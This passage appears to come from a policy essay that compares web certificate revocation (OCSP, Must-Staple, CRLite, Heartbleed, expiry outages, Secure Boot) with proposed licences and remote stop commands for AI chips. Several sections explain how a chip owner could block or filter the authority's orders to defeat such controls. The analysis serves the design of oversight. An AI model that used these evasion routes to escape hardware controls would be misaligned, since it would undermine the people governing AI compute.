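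Recent tests gave different results. Chrome and Firefox both accepted Huston's revoked certificate, but in *Information on macOS tracking/updating of CRLs*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a programmer reports that they usually blocked a test site with a revoked certificate, while Safari on a newly installed Mac opened it. Each test used only one site, so the results show that browsers still accept some revoked certificates, but not how often.

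### Is a chip more like a browser or like signed software?

Langley made an exception for signed software, where he thought even a soft-fail check was worth having. Software makers sign their programs so that users can recognise genuine copies, and a thief who steals a maker's key can sign malicious programs with it. The thief can e-mail such a program to a victim without being near the victim's network. If the victim's computer checks whether the maker's certificate is still good, the thief also has to intercept that query, which is much harder than sending an e-mail.

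The difference is whether the person who wants the check to fail already controls the network route it uses. Here, a chip in its owner's data centre resembles the browser, and the authority is worse off than in any of Langley's cases. Someone with a fake Wi-Fi access point controls a victim's connection only while the victim is using it, whereas a data centre's owner controls its routers and cables all the time and doesn't have to trick anybody.

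This also weakens a defence that works fairly well for browsers. Langley noted in 2012 that an attacker who wants to keep a pushed revocation list from a user has to block updates constantly from the moment of revocation, not just during the attack. That is difficult for a stranger on the same Wi-Fi network, but a data-centre owner would only have to set up a filter and leave it running.

Other arrangements look more like the software case. Suppose a cloud company rents out its chips and an authority wants to stop one of the company's customers. The customer normally controls the programs on the rented machines but not the network around them, so a stop order would probably reach the chips. But a cloud company willing to pass on the order could close the customer's account instead. The switch in the chip would matter mainly as a backup, for instance if the customer had hacked the company's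 systems.

Whether the owner of a chip could block a check against the list of banned chips depends on where the check is made. A company that wants to rent chips can check their certificates with NVIDIA first. The owner can't block the query if the company sends it from its own office, but can if the checking program runs inside the owner's data centre. If the owner does block it, a program that uses soft-fail would approve a banned chip.

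Some organisations do run strict checks. text/plain's *Certificate Revocation in Microsoft Edge* (2022) describes a setting that makes the browser reject certificates from a company's private CA whenever it can't complete the revocation check. Ristić thinks OCSP may survive in such private systems, where the same party controls both ends. A chip maker could build an equally strict rule into its hardware, but the chip's owner, at the other end, might do everything possible to defeat it.

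### Could a large data centre cut itself off?

A supporter of stop commands might reply that a large data centre, unlike a laptop in a hotel, needs outside connections to do business and is hard to hide from inspectors.

A company that sells access to an AI model can't disconnect its building without losing its customers, but it could block the authority's orders and let other traffic through. Hotel networks already do something similar by accident when they let a login page through but block the CA's servers. The authority could discourage this filtering by sending its orders together with something the owner wants, such as encrypted firmware updates, though an owner who was content with the old firmware could refuse those too. A company that is training a model depends less on outside connections than one serving customers, since it can load the training data beforehand.

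Inspection is the stronger part of the reply. Chips would still use soft-fail, but if they had to report regularly, the authority would notice when one stopped. It could then call the owner and, if the explanation was poor, send someone to look. Mutton suggested a mild version of this for browsers, which could open a page without up-to-date revocation information but remove the padlock symbol.

False alarms would have to be rare enough for the authority to follow up. If each of the million chips in Petrie's calculation reported once a day, and 10% of the reports failed, as with the OCSP checks in Mozilla's tracker, the authority would have 100,000 missed reports to explain every day. Data centres should have far more reliable connections than people using hotel Wi-Fi, and the authority could wait until a chip had missed several reports in a row before investigating. Even with a 10% failure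 rate, only 1,000 of the million chips would miss any given three reports in a row if failures were independent. In practice, one broken cable could cut off every chip in a building, but one phone call might then be enough to explain all the missed reports.

Inspection works best on owners who fear being caught. In the setting CNAS calls openly adversarial, the owner doesn't care who knows, and a government protecting its own data centres could turn inspectors away. Smuggled chips may have no known address to inspect. Even a cooperative visit could take days to arrange, and the chips would keep computing until then. Inspectors who get into the building can cut the power, so at a known site the main advantage of a remote stop command is speed, and the command is faster only if the owner lets it through.

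## What happens when devices stop without fresh approval?

Operating licences remove the owner's reason to block the authority's messages, but a fault in the approval system can stop chips whose owners have done nothing wrong. On the web, a certificate feature called Must-Staple required fresh approval on a small scale. Some companies have created the same requirement by accident, when a certificate their products depended on expired.

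### Must-Staple

Ordinary stapling is optional, so an impostor with a stolen certificate can leave out the OCSP reply, and a soft-fail browser will connect anyway. Must-Staple, a standard since October 2015, is a marker inside the certificate that requires browsers to refuse the connection unless the server sends a valid reply. The CA's signature covers the marker, so a thief can't remove it. Site owners had to request it, which limited hard-fail to sites that had accepted the risk.

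Must-Staple needed reliable OCSP servers, web servers that fetched and stored the replies properly, and browsers that enforced the rule. *Is the Web Ready for OCSP Must-Staple?* (Chung, Lok and colleagues, 2018) tested all three. Only 29,709 of about 113 million valid certificates had the Must-Staple marker.

To test browsers, the researchers set up a site with a Must-Staple certificate and turned stapling off, so every browser should have refused to connect. Of 16 combinations of browser and operating system, only Firefox on Windows, Mac, Linux and Android refused. The others opened the site without sending an OCSP query of their own. Chrome's developers had decided against enforcement for the time being. In *Feature request*, a discussion of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, one participant explained that measurements from users showed the feature was "not quite ready for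 prime time".

To test the CAs, Chung and colleagues queried 536 OCSP servers every hour for more than four months, from six places around the world. About 37% of the servers had at least one outage, typically lasting a few hours. When Comodo's servers failed for two hours on 25 April, three of the six test locations could not get replies for about 163,000 of the million most popular sites. Six servers belonging to another CA answered every query with "0" for six hours. About 17% of the servers sent replies that became valid at the moment they were sent, so a computer whose clock was slightly behind would have rejected them as not yet valid.

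Chung and colleagues still thought the OCSP servers were good enough, because a typical reply was valid for a week. A site that fetched a new reply well before the old one expired could get through an outage of several days.

Faults in web server software wasted this margin. When Apache, a popular web server program, got no answer from the CA, it threw away its stored reply even if it was still valid. A brief fault at the CA could immediately make a Must-Staple site unreachable in Firefox. Nginx, Apache's main rival, kept its stored reply until it expired, but it didn't fetch one until the first visitor arrived, so Firefox would turn that visitor away.

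Let's Encrypt, which issued 97% of the Must-Staple certificates in the 2018 study, has since dropped the feature. Besides the closure of the OCSP service, *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* (Aas, 2024) gave two reasons: most browsers had never supported Must-Staple, and popular web servers still handled stapling in ways that risked serious downtime. Customers who had recently used the feature had until 7 May 2025 to stop requesting it (Let's Encrypt, *Support for OCSP Must-Staple Now Disabled*).

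Chips wouldn't depend on browser support, so the Apache fault is more relevant to them. A data centre would need software to collect licences and pass them to its chips, and a careless error in that software could stop the chips even if the authority's servers were working or had failed only briefly. Data-centre owners would at least have a strong reason to find and fix such errors, whereas few website owners did with Must-Staple.

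### When a certificate expires

On 7 March 2018, Oculus Rift virtual-reality headsets stopped working around the world. Oculus had signed part of the headset's PC software with a certificate that expired that day, and had left out the timestamp that would have proved the signature was made while the certificate was valid. Oculus released a fix the next day, but owners had to download and install it themselves because the fault had also disabled the automatic updater.

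That December, an expired certificate in Ericsson's network software took millions of smartphones offline in Britain and Japan. According to a Verge report copied on thevergetoday.pages.dev (2018), the fault affected operators in 11 countries, and the British operator O2 had its 4G network back early the next day. Ericsson fixed the problem by withdrawing the faulty software. In a statement quoted in AppViewX's *How a Single Digital Certificate Expiry Impacted 11 Countries?*, the company said that most of the affected operators had restored service during the first day. The phones had no fault, and their owners could do nothing to fix the problem.

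Firefox's add-ons failed more gradually. On 4 May 2019, a certificate that Mozilla used to sign add-ons expired, and Firefox began disabling ad blockers, password managers and almost every other add-on. Firefox rechecked the signatures about once a day, so some users lost their add-ons at once while others had hours before the next check. Mozilla used this delay to switch off the recheck for people whose add-ons still worked. Within about 12 hours, it sent out a replacement certificate through a channel meant for experiments. The next day, it released a corrected version of Firefox for users who had turned that channel off.

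When a certificate lasts for years, people may have forgotten about it by the time it expires. Second-generation Chromecasts, Google devices that play online video on a television, stopped working in March 2025. Sectigo's *Company Outages Infographic 2026* traces the failure to a ten-year certificate issued in 2015. Google began sending out a fix several days later. Sectigo also lists a 90-minute failure of a Bank of England payments system and an expired certificate that locked players out of the game League of Legends for hours, ten years after the game last had the same problem.

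Such failures continued in 2026. In March, an expired certificate took down a portal for Cisco's Secure Access service worldwide, according to Cisco's *[Secure Access] Global, App Portal Certificate Expired* (2026). On 31 August, some customers lost access to their Microsoft 365 e-mail. Error messages pointed to an expired certificate, but Microsoft had confirmed only the outage, not its cause, according to Born's Tech and Windows World's *EX1464935* (2026). More than a third of organisations in a survey published by DigiCert (2026) had suffered an outage from an expired certificate in the past year. DigiCert sells certificates and tools for managing them, so it benefits from making the problem look large, but the individual cases show that even big technology companies miss expiry dates.

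Devices that have missed earlier updates are harder to fix. Duo, a Cisco app for approving logins, relied on a root certificate that expired in February 2026. Stanford University IT's *Duo cert expiration FAQs* warned administrators that old versions of the software would stop working on 31 March. Stephen F. Austin State University's *Duo Mobile Access Issues Caused by Expired DigiCert Certificates (Unsupported Devices)* gives replacement as the remedy for phones too old to update. Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* says that certificates used by Windows Update will also expire, in May and June 2027, and that IT staff need to act before then for some versions of Windows. A computer that misses the change could lose the connection it would normally use to receive a repair.

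Petrie's security blocks would avoid the most direct form of this fault. Each block holds a public key with no expiry date and counts operations instead of days, so it has no clock that could be wrong. But the surrounding equipment would probably use ordinary certificates. If the certificate on the authority's licensing server expired, the data centre's software might refuse to connect, and the chips would use up their allowances even though the authority was willing to renew them.

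### Overloaded servers and mistaken revocations

Apple's Macs use OCSP to check a software maker's certificate when a user opens a program. On 12 November 2020, the day Apple released a new version of macOS, its OCSP server became very slow. For several hours, Macs around the world took a long time to open programs or appeared to freeze. The check was soft-fail, so programs opened normally on a Mac with no internet connection, but it wasn't designed to handle a slow server. Some users got their Macs working by disconnecting them from the network. Apple fixed the server and promised better protection against such failures.

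A licensing authority would face its heaviest load just after an outage, when many chips needed licences at once. Petrie allows for two licences per block per day. If all the chips had run out of licences, a service built for only that average load would need 12 hours to give every block one licence. A two-hour fault could then keep some chips idle for half a day. The authority could avoid this by paying for spare capacity, or serve the most important users first to shorten their wait.

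A mistaken revocation is worse than an outage in one respect, because devices may store the wrong answer. On 13 October 2016, the CA GlobalSign revoked a certificate that linked two of its own roots. Its OCSP system then wrongly reported several intermediate certificates as revoked too, and browsers rejected sites that depended on them, including Wikipedia. GlobalSign corrected its servers the same day, but browsers that had stored a "revoked" reply could keep using it for up to four days, so the sites stayed blocked for some visitors. Users could delete the stored replies, and site owners could install a different intermediate certificate.

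Storing replies helped sites during the outages that Chung and colleagues measured, because the stored reply was "good", but it prolonged GlobalSign's error because the stored reply was "revoked". Expiring licences handle such errors better than stop commands do. If the authority refuses a renewal by mistake, the chip has no "revoked" message to store and runs until its current licence is used up. The owner can complain in the meantime and may never lose any computing time. A mistaken stop command would halt the chip as soon as it arrived.

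### NVIDIA's OCSP service

Some of these problems also arise with NVIDIA's OCSP service for AI hardware. The example reply in NVIDIA's documentation was valid for exactly 24 hours, from 11 to 12 September 2024. Someone who saves such a reply can keep checking the same certificate through an outage of up to a day. Requiring a new reply for every check reveals a revocation sooner but removes that protection.

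The service's own certificates also expire. In the same example, the certificate for the key that signed the reply was due to expire on 31 October 2026. NVIDIA has to replace such certificates in time, or programs that check its replies will reject them even while its servers are running.

One user tried to verify an H200, a newer relative of the H100, on a network cut off from the internet. The verification failed because the OCSP query timed out. Running NVIDIA's checking program locally didn't help, because it still needed online services for the certificate status and reference data about the chip's firmware.

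In that case the user lost the proof of the chip's state, but the failed query didn't switch the chip off. Losing the proof would matter most to someone who can't work without it. A hospital that had promised to process patient records only on verified chips might have to stop, much as if the chips had failed.

NVIDIA's checking software also recognises a "hold" status, which suspends a certificate without permanently revoking it, and lets users choose to accept certificates on hold. A hold seems useful for a chip that has gone missing and may turn up again. Li and Feigenbaum, in *Nonmonotonicity, User Interfaces, and Risk Assessment in Certificate Revocation*, recommended banning holds from certificate systems. An auditor needs only one date to know when a certificate was good if revocation is permanent, but needs a record of every change if it can be reversed. They suggested revoking the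 certificate and issuing a new one later, which is easy for a website but may be awkward for a chip that left the factory with its certificate installed. A licensing authority could instead allow holds and keep the full record itself.

### How long should a licence last?

Suppose a licence lasts seven days and the owner renews it every day for a full seven days. A chip then always has six to seven days left, so it halts that long after the authority stops granting renewals. If the authority's servers fail, no chip stops during the first six days.

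More generally, if a licence lasts *L* days and the owner renews it every *R* days, the chip stops between *L − R* and *L* days after renewals are cut off, and an outage of up to *L − R* days doesn't interrupt it. This assumes that the chip runs continuously and doesn't restart.

| Licence lasts | Renewed every | Time for a stop to take effect | Longest harmless outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10 minutes | 50 to 60 minutes | 50 minutes |
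| 24 hours | 12 hours | 12 to 24 hours | 12 hours |
| 24 hours | 1 hour | 23 to 24 hours | 23 hours |
| 7 days | 7 days | 0 to 7 days | None |
| 7 days | 1 day | 6 to 7 days | 6 days |
| 30 days | 1 day | 29 to 30 days | 29 days |

The slowest stop always takes one renewal interval longer than the longest harmless outage. Renewing more often narrows this gap but can't close it. An authority that wants chips to keep working for a week without its servers must therefore accept that stopping them will take at least a week.

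Real outages suggest how long licences need to last. On 8 May 2026, Let's Encrypt found a problem with a certificate for its new roots and stopped issuing certificates for 2 hours and 26 minutes, according to VPNCentral's *Let’s Encrypt Restores Certificate Issuance After Cross-Signed Root Incident* (2026). Certificates it had already issued kept working. If a licensing authority had stopped issuing licences for the same time, one-hour licences would have run out and left chips idle for about an hour and a half, but none of the 24-hour licences in the table would have run out.

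A longer outage shows why the renewal interval matters. Neat, which makes video-conferencing equipment, reported in its *Technical Update* (2025) that an expired intermediate certificate had disrupted its cloud services for 18 hours. If chips had 24-hour licences renewed every 12 hours, with renewals spread evenly through the day, an outage of that length would stop about half of them. Renewing hourly would keep them all running.

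Shorter licences also make the system more attractive to attackers, who could flood the authority's servers as Langley feared they would flood a CA's. With one-hour licences, an attacker could begin to disable chips after 50 minutes. With weekly licences renewed daily, the attacker would have to keep the servers offline for six days, giving the authority time to restore them or find another way to deliver licences.

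The harm from a slow stop depends on what the stop is for. If a company begins a three-month training run without permission, stopping it a week after the authority finds out could still prevent most of the work. A week's delay would make the stop useless against an AI system that was attacking other computers. To stop an attack, the authority would need either licences that last only minutes and servers that almost never go down, or some faster method in addition to licences.

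Petrie's blocks count operations rather than days, so the authority couldn't tell from the calendar alone when a chip would stop. A chip that works half the time would take 14 days to use an allowance meant for seven days of continuous use, though it would do no more computing than a chip that used the same allowance in seven.

### Restarting during an outage

A seven-day licence gives much less protection against an outage if the chip has to restart. The blocks in Petrie's 2025 design start with no allowance when powered on, so a chip that restarts during an outage stays off until the authority is available again, even if it had six days left on its licence when it shut down.

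If an operator restarts each of its 100,000 chips once every 30 days for maintenance, on an evenly spread schedule, 20,000 of them would be due for a restart during a six-day outage. The operator could postpone that maintenance, but it could not postpone a power cut, which might stop every chip in the building. If a storm cut both the electricity and the network, the data centre could get its power back before its chips could get permission to run.

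Websites with Must-Staple had a similar weakness. In *What will happen to Must-Staple*, a thread on Let's Encrypt's user forum, one participant warned that just restarting or reloading a server might break a site once OCSP support ended. Neat's outage also mainly affected newly set-up devices, while many existing ones kept working.

For network failures, Petrie suggests satellite links or physically carrying licences on storage devices. A courier would have to collect the nonces from the chips, take them to the authority and return with the signed licences. The data would fit on a small portable drive. For 100,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each, the nonces would take up 16 gigabytes and the signatures about 64 gigabytes, at a typical 64 bytes each. But a courier can't help if the authority's signing system has failed.

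Another of Petrie's block designs would allow a spare licence for restarts, although he proposes it to avoid relying on random numbers. Each block forms its nonce from its own identity number and a permanent count of the licences it has used, so the authority could work out the next nonce in advance and sign a licence for it. Petrie estimates that 2,000 permanent memory bits per block would be enough for daily licences over five years. A spare would delay the stop, because an owner with one unused seven-day licence could keep a chip running for up to 14 days after the authority stopped renewing. Restarts would also use up the permanent bits faster.

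### Who should decide how fresh the approval must be?

In *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?* (1998), the cryptographer Ronald Rivest argued that the party relying on a certificate should decide how recent the proof of its validity must be, because that party bears the risk if the certificate is no longer good. His example was an electronic badge-checker on the door of a sensitive room. It might need proof from the past day that someone still works for the company, which a weekly revocation list can't provide. The person at the door should get and present that proof, so that the checker doesn't have to search for it.

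In *A response to "can we eliminate certificate revocation lists?"*, Patrick McDaniel and Aviel Rubin (2001) argued that Rivest's objections depended on assumptions about the setting, and that revocation lists were the most efficient method in some settings. They also questioned who bears the risk. By Li and Feigenbaum's account of the argument, a customer who sends a credit-card number to an impostor usually has limited liability, while the genuine shop may lose its reputation.

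Li and Feigenbaum mostly sided with Rivest. They argued that a shop whose key has been stolen has already suffered most of the damage to its reputation, so one more fraudulent purchase adds little. More importantly, only the customer's browser can refuse the certificate at the time of purchase. An insurer that covers the customer's losses can set a rule about how recent the proof must be, but it can only check afterwards whether the customer followed it.

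Rivest's principle works well for attestation. A customer who rents chips and sends them confidential data bears the risk of trusting a compromised chip, so the customer should decide whether to accept a day-old reply from NVIDIA or require a new one.

This argument is harder to apply to operating licences. An owner who could choose a licence's length would want a very long one, because other people may bear most of the harm if an unauthorised chip keeps running. If the authority chose instead, it might make licences too short, since the owner bears much of the loss when a legitimate chip stops by mistake. Li and Feigenbaum's point about enforcement also changes, because the hardware can apply the authority's rule whether or not the owner agrees. The authority therefore needs the owner's cooperation less and has less reason to consider the owner's losses.

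Another of Rivest's ideas, a certificate with three phases, offers a partial compromise. The certificate is first "guaranteed", when everyone can rely on it, then "probable", when a cautious person would ask for newer proof, and finally "expired". A chip licence could similarly allow full speed for three days, one-fifth speed for the next four, and nothing after that. With daily renewal, a six-day outage would slow chips but not stop them. After a valid decision to stop, a chip could do at most 3.8 days' worth of full-speed work, compared with seven under an ordinary seven-day licence.

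## Can a revocation reach every device in time?

After the Heartbleed bug was disclosed in April 2014, websites needed to have a very large number of certificates revoked at once. Besides repairing its software, each affected site had to make a new key, get a new certificate for it, and have its CA revoke the old certificate. Most sites never completed all three steps.

### Heartbleed

Netcraft's *Heartbleed certificate revocation tsunami yet to arrive* reported more than 500,000 affected certificates. In the first few days, site owners replaced only about 30,000 of them, and CAs revoked even fewer. Some who hurried made mistakes. One CA issued PayPal new certificates in the name of "PayPal, Inc. a", even though that kind of certificate requires a careful check of the company's legal name.

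In *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues tracked the certificates of the million most popular domains through roughly weekly internet scans. Three weeks after the Heartbleed announcement, owners had not replaced 73% of the 107,712 vulnerable certificates they identified, and CAs had not revoked 87%. The curve they fitted to the unrevoked share levels off at 83%, which suggests that CAs would have revoked few more even with more time.

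Many owners who replaced a certificate because of Heartbleed left out a step. In 60% of cases they didn't revoke the old certificate, so a thief could go on using it. About 4% of the replacements reused the old key, so a thief who had that key could use it with the new certificate too. Netcraft's *Keys left unchanged in many Heartbleed replacement certificates* found that only 14% of affected websites had replaced the certificate, changed the key and revoked the old certificate.

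Zhang and colleagues concluded that people were causing the delays, though they couldn't tell whether the site owners or the CAs' staff were responsible. The number of revocations dropped every weekend. The CAs' publishing systems were not the main cause, since 95% of the revocation lists were less than a day old when the researchers downloaded them, so the CAs had regular chances to add entries.

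An authority that stopped AI chips by letting their licences lapse would not need the owners to do anything, but it would still need someone to tell it which chips to stop. The victim of a theft would probably report it, but a company breaking the rules would not report itself.

Publishing the revocations was expensive too. Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for other websites, replaced and revoked all the certificates it managed for customers. According to its paper *The Hidden Costs of Heartbleed* (2014), this increased one of GlobalSign's revocation lists from about 22 kilobytes to 4.7 megabytes within days. Downloads of the list added around 40 gigabits per second to the internet's traffic. Cloudflare estimated that this would have cost GlobalSign $400,000 a month at average bandwidth prices, or more than $950,000 at Amazon's list prices, but Cloudflare carried most of the traffic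 for free. The larger list also disrupted Cloudflare's storage systems, according to its *Heartbleed Revisited*.

Most of the downloads came from Windows machines, each of which fetched thousands of serial numbers to check one or two. For ordinary certificates, Chrome neither fetched the revocation list nor queried the CA, so Netcraft's *Chrome users oblivious to Heartbleed revocation tsunami* concluded that most Chrome users were "left in the dark".

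### Sending the list in advance

Chrome relied on a pushed revocation list called a CRLSet, which Langley had announced on ImperialViolet in 2012. Before then, browser makers responded to serious incidents by releasing a new version of the browser, which protected users only after they restarted it. With CRLSets, Google collects the CAs' revocation lists, selects the revocations it considers important and sends them to every copy of Chrome, which applies them without a restart.

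Google kept the file small by leaving out revocations made for administrative reasons, which Langley said were the vast majority. In practice, the file left out nearly all revocations. Smith and colleagues cite a 2015 finding that only 0.35% of revoked certificates had ever appeared in a CRLSet. By Mozilla's count in 2025, the share was about 1%, or 35,000 out of four million.

The selection has become more useful than that figure suggests. In 2024, Chrome began including certificates that CAs had revoked because of a compromised key, and a Chrome developer said the browser should now block them within 24 to 48 hours. But this works only if someone records key compromise as the reason for the revocation. After Heartbleed, only about 1% of the revocations that Zhang and colleagues linked to the bug gave that reason, although it presumably applied to nearly all of them.

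Firefox's first pushed list, OneCRL, covered only revoked intermediate certificates. These are few but dangerous, because whoever holds an intermediate's key can issue certificates for almost any site. In 2014, Mutton found that Firefox still accepted sites certified by a revoked McAfee intermediate, because it checked only the site's own certificate for revocation. Only a new version of Firefox could have fixed this. Weak CA keys still turn up. In *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, Helme (2026) recovered one that was the number 4.

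Researchers proposed a way to push every revocation in 2017, under the name CRLite. It relies on public logs in which CAs record the certificates they issue. Because the logs list almost every certificate, Mozilla can work out in advance which ones its compressed file would get wrong. In the version that Schanck describes, the process is as follows:

1. Mozilla's server gathers all the unexpired certificates from the logs and uses the CAs' data to sort them into revoked and valid.
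2. It builds a filter from the revoked ones. The filter is a compact table that answers "possibly revoked" or "not revoked". It catches every revoked certificate, but also raises false alarms about some valid ones.
3. The server runs all the valid certificates through the filter to find the false alarms.
4. It builds a second table that gives a one-bit answer, revoked or valid, for each certificate that the filter flags.
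5. Firefox downloads both tables and looks up each site's certificate on the user's own device, which takes around 10 microseconds per table pair.

The file is small because neither table stores serial numbers. On 31 October 2024, there were 903 million valid certificates and 8.7 million revoked ones. With these numbers, Schanck's design lets the filter wrongly flag about one valid certificate in 64, or 14 million. The filter needs roughly six bits for each revoked certificate, and the second table needs one bit for each of the 23 million certificates the filter flags. That comes to between nine and ten megabytes. Schanck reduced this to seven megabytes by treating each CA separately, since some revoke a much larger share of their certificates than others.

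Earlier versions of CRLite had been too large to switch on for everyone. By August 2025, according to Mozilla, all desktop Firefox users had it, and it downloaded only about 300 kilobytes a day, while the CAs' full lists came to 300 megabytes. In an earlier trial, the file covered 93% of certificate checks. Another 5% involved certificates missing from the file, probably because they were very new or came from private CAs, and in the remaining 2% the user hadn't downloaded a file.

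Phones may not get every revocation. jschanck's *Enable CRLite on mobile*, a ticket on Mozilla's bug tracker, shows that Firefox 145 brought CRLite to Android using a "priority" version of the data. In a briefing, Mozilla (2024) had used "priority" for revocations made because a key was compromised, a privilege was withdrawn or the holder had ceased operating. Yet in 2025 Mozilla argued that a browser had to include every revocation, because about half had no stated reason and some of those probably concerned security.

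Sorting revocations by importance is hard even for one organisation. Wilson (2026), in *Mozilla News*, set out a plan to divide them into "security-significant" and "administrative", partly to make CRLite faster and smaller. The plan treats revocations for cessation of operation as administrative, although Mozilla had counted them as a priority 17 months earlier. These revocations can still matter for security, because a domain's former owner may hold a working key for it.

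A list of banned AI chips could avoid this choice because it would be so short. Smith and colleagues propose that CAs number their certificates in order and publish one bit for each, set to 1 if the certificate is revoked. A chip maker could publish the status of a million chips this way in 125 kilobytes, even without compression.

Mass revocations need not make the list much larger. Schanck imagines a CA with 180 million certificates that normally take up 0.29 megabytes of the CRLite file. If the CA suddenly revoked half of them at random, they would take up 25.4 megabytes. But if it revoked everything it issued in one bad week, and the file grouped certificates by expiry date, they would take up no more space than before, because recording that a whole group is revoked needs almost no space. Some mass revocations affect only part of a group. Let's Encrypt revoked 1.7 million certificates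 in 2020 after finding a bug in its checks, but these included only about 2% of its certificates due to expire that March (Korzhitskii 2021, *Revocation Statuses on the Internet*). Banning an entire faulty batch of chips would be closer to revoking a whole week's certificates, if the list grouped chips by batch.

Delivering the list is harder. Langley points out that an attacker must block a pushed list continuously. This helps Firefox, which updates its list every 12 hours, but not a chip whose owner controls the network and can block every update. A designer could make the chip stop working when its list is more than a week old, but the list would then become a weekly operating licence, and an outage at the authority could stop every chip.

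### Closing the query service

Once revocation lists were being pushed to browsers, CAs had less reason to answer queries about individual certificates. Let's Encrypt's OCSP service was handling more than 140,000 queries a second before it closed in August 2025. Aas reports that only about 15,000 a second reached Let's Encrypt's own servers. The delivery network Akamai presumably answered the rest from stored copies.

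Let's Encrypt could close its OCSP service without breaking anything because its certificates lasted only 90 days. It stopped putting the OCSP address in new certificates, waited for the old ones to expire, and then turned off the servers. A chip authority retiring an old licensing service would have to wait for the chips that depended on it to wear out, unless owners could update the chips.

Aas also warned that the law might compel a CA to record who was visiting which site. A chip authority would gather sensitive information too. Petrie's security blocks use up their allowance as they work, so an owner's licence requests would show roughly how much computing the owner was doing. AI companies might not want a regulator, especially a foreign one, to hold that record.

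### Letting certificates expire

The third approach on the web is to make certificates expire so soon that revocation matters less. Zhang and colleagues recommended shorter lifetimes after finding that some certificates exposed by Heartbleed would remain valid until 2020 if nobody revoked them. If the vulnerable certificates had each lasted 47 days, with their expiry dates spread evenly, about 45% would have expired within three weeks, compared with the 13% that CAs revoked in that time. Owners would still have needed to switch to a new key when they renewed.

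The CA/Browser Forum voted for the 47-day limit in April 2025, on a proposal first made by Apple, according to Heaton (2026), in *The HTTPS padlock is about to need renewing eight times a year*. The previous limit was 398 days, and the timetable lowers it to 100 days in March 2027. Let's Encrypt is moving faster. Its standard certificate will last 64 days from February 2027 and 45 days from 2028, according to Arghire (2026), in *Let’s Encrypt Cuts Default Certificate Validity to 64 Days*. Let’s Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* (2025) gives two reasons for the change: a stolen key is useful for less time, and revocation systems have fewer certificates to track.

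Let's Encrypt also offers certificates that last 160 hours, or a little under seven days. Industry rules don't require CAs to support revocation for certificates this short-lived. If somebody steals the key, the owner replaces the key and the old certificate expires within a week. This leaves a thief about as much time as OCSP did, since a "good" reply from Let's Encrypt was valid for seven days.

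A rule change due in 2027 shows how well expiry can handle large numbers of certificates. On 15 March, Chrome plans to stop trusting certificates from CAs that use a common type of key called P-256. Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, found that these make up about a quarter of all currently valid web certificates. Nearly all of them will expire before the deadline, and most site owners won't notice because their next automatic renewal will bring a different kind of certificate. If certificates lasted several years, Chrome would have to wait much longer or block a large part of the web.

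Short lifetimes make issuing certificates more work. Ristić (2026), in *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates*, expects an automated protocol called ACME to do most of it, along with an extension that lets a CA tell sites to renew early. That would have helped after Heartbleed, when many owners did nothing. But some equipment can't use such tools. Heaton cites office phone systems and factory machines whose certificates someone renews by hand about once a year, and expects that the ones relying on a person's memory will break.

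An operating licence for a chip is essentially a short-lived certificate, and the web's experience with these is encouraging, since hundreds of millions of sites now renew theirs automatically. However, a website whose renewal fails usually has weeks to fix the problem, because its software tries again long before the certificate expires, whereas a chip with a one-day licence would have only hours.

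### A ban list inside the computer

Hardware often stays in use much longer than a certificate. The best-known attempt at revocation in hardware is UEFI Secure Boot, which most PCs and servers now have. When the computer starts, its firmware checks the program that loads the operating system and refuses to run it if it lacks a trusted signature or appears on a ban list. The firmware keeps the trusted keys and the ban list in a small amount of memory on the motherboard, and Microsoft manages both for most PCs.

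In July 2020, the security firm Eclypsium announced a flaw called BootHole in GRUB, the program that starts most Linux systems. Even after GRUB was fixed, an attacker could install an old copy whose signature was still valid, so the firmware had to ban the old copies. This took 150 entries for individual programs and three for certificates, which together filled about 10 of the 32 kilobytes that a typical computer has for its list of banned software. Two more incidents of that size would have nearly filled it. Microsoft initially offered the bans only as an untested update for administrators to install by hand, while it checked that the bans wouldn't stop legitimate machines from starting.

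The next serious case showed that such caution could leave computers open to attack. In January 2022, Microsoft corrected a flaw in the program that starts Windows, but it didn't ban the flawed copies. Criminals then built BlackLotus, malicious software that brought its own flawed copy and used it to take control of fully updated computers before Windows had loaded. The security firm ESET published an analysis of BlackLotus in March 2023. Microsoft released bans that May but left them switched off, and planned to make them compulsory only in later stages, because they would also block old installation discs, recovery drives and backups, and even wiping the disk would not undo them.

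To save memory, developers had meanwhile given Linux start-up programs version numbers, so that one short entry could ban every version below a certain number. Microsoft used this method in a Windows update of August 2024. Microsoft intended the update to skip computers that had both Windows and Linux, because the ban might block an older Linux system, but the update failed to detect some of them. Their owners could no longer start Linux and saw the message "Something has gone seriously wrong". Microsoft took the ban out of the following month's update and released a permanent fix in May 2025.

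The Microsoft certificates that most PCs have relied on for Secure Boot date from 2011 and expired between June and October 2026. A computer without the 2023 replacements should still start, since the firmware doesn't enforce the expiry dates, but it can't accept future revocations signed with the new key. Some of these computers need new firmware from a manufacturer that may no longer support them.

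Petrie's security blocks don't need a ban list, because each block only has to store a public key and an allowance. The 2024 firmware design, however, has the same weakness as Secure Boot. If someone found a flaw in a signed release, the authority would need every owner to install a newer one and use up a scarce fuse to block the old one. It could refuse to license chips that still ran the flawed release, but that wouldn't pressure owners to update if the flaw let the chips run without a licence.

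BlackLotus also shows that a slow revocation can be deliberate. Microsoft could have banned the flawed programs sooner, but that would have disabled more legitimate computers. A chip authority that discovered a flaw in widely used firmware would face the same decision, and revoking quickly could disable data centres.

### How many signatures would the chips need?

Licences avoid the need to deliver a ban, but the authority has to keep signing them. Petrie calculates that licensing a million chips would take two billion signatures a day, which is about 23,000 a second.

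Every licence needs a fresh signature, so a content delivery network couldn't answer most requests from its cache the way Akamai did for OCSP. Petrie's load is therefore best compared with the 15,000 queries a second that reached Let's Encrypt's own servers, and is about one and a half times as large.

A million chips is now too low a figure. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s. The number of physical chips differs, because a newer chip can do the work of several H100s and an older one does less, but 15 million gives an idea of the scale. The table shows the load, assuming Petrie's two licences a day and a typical 64-byte signature.

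| Chips | Blocks per chip | Signatures per second | Signature data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | 23,000 | 12 megabits per second |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 230,000 | 120 megabits per second |
| 15 million | 1,000 | 350,000 | 180 megabits per second |
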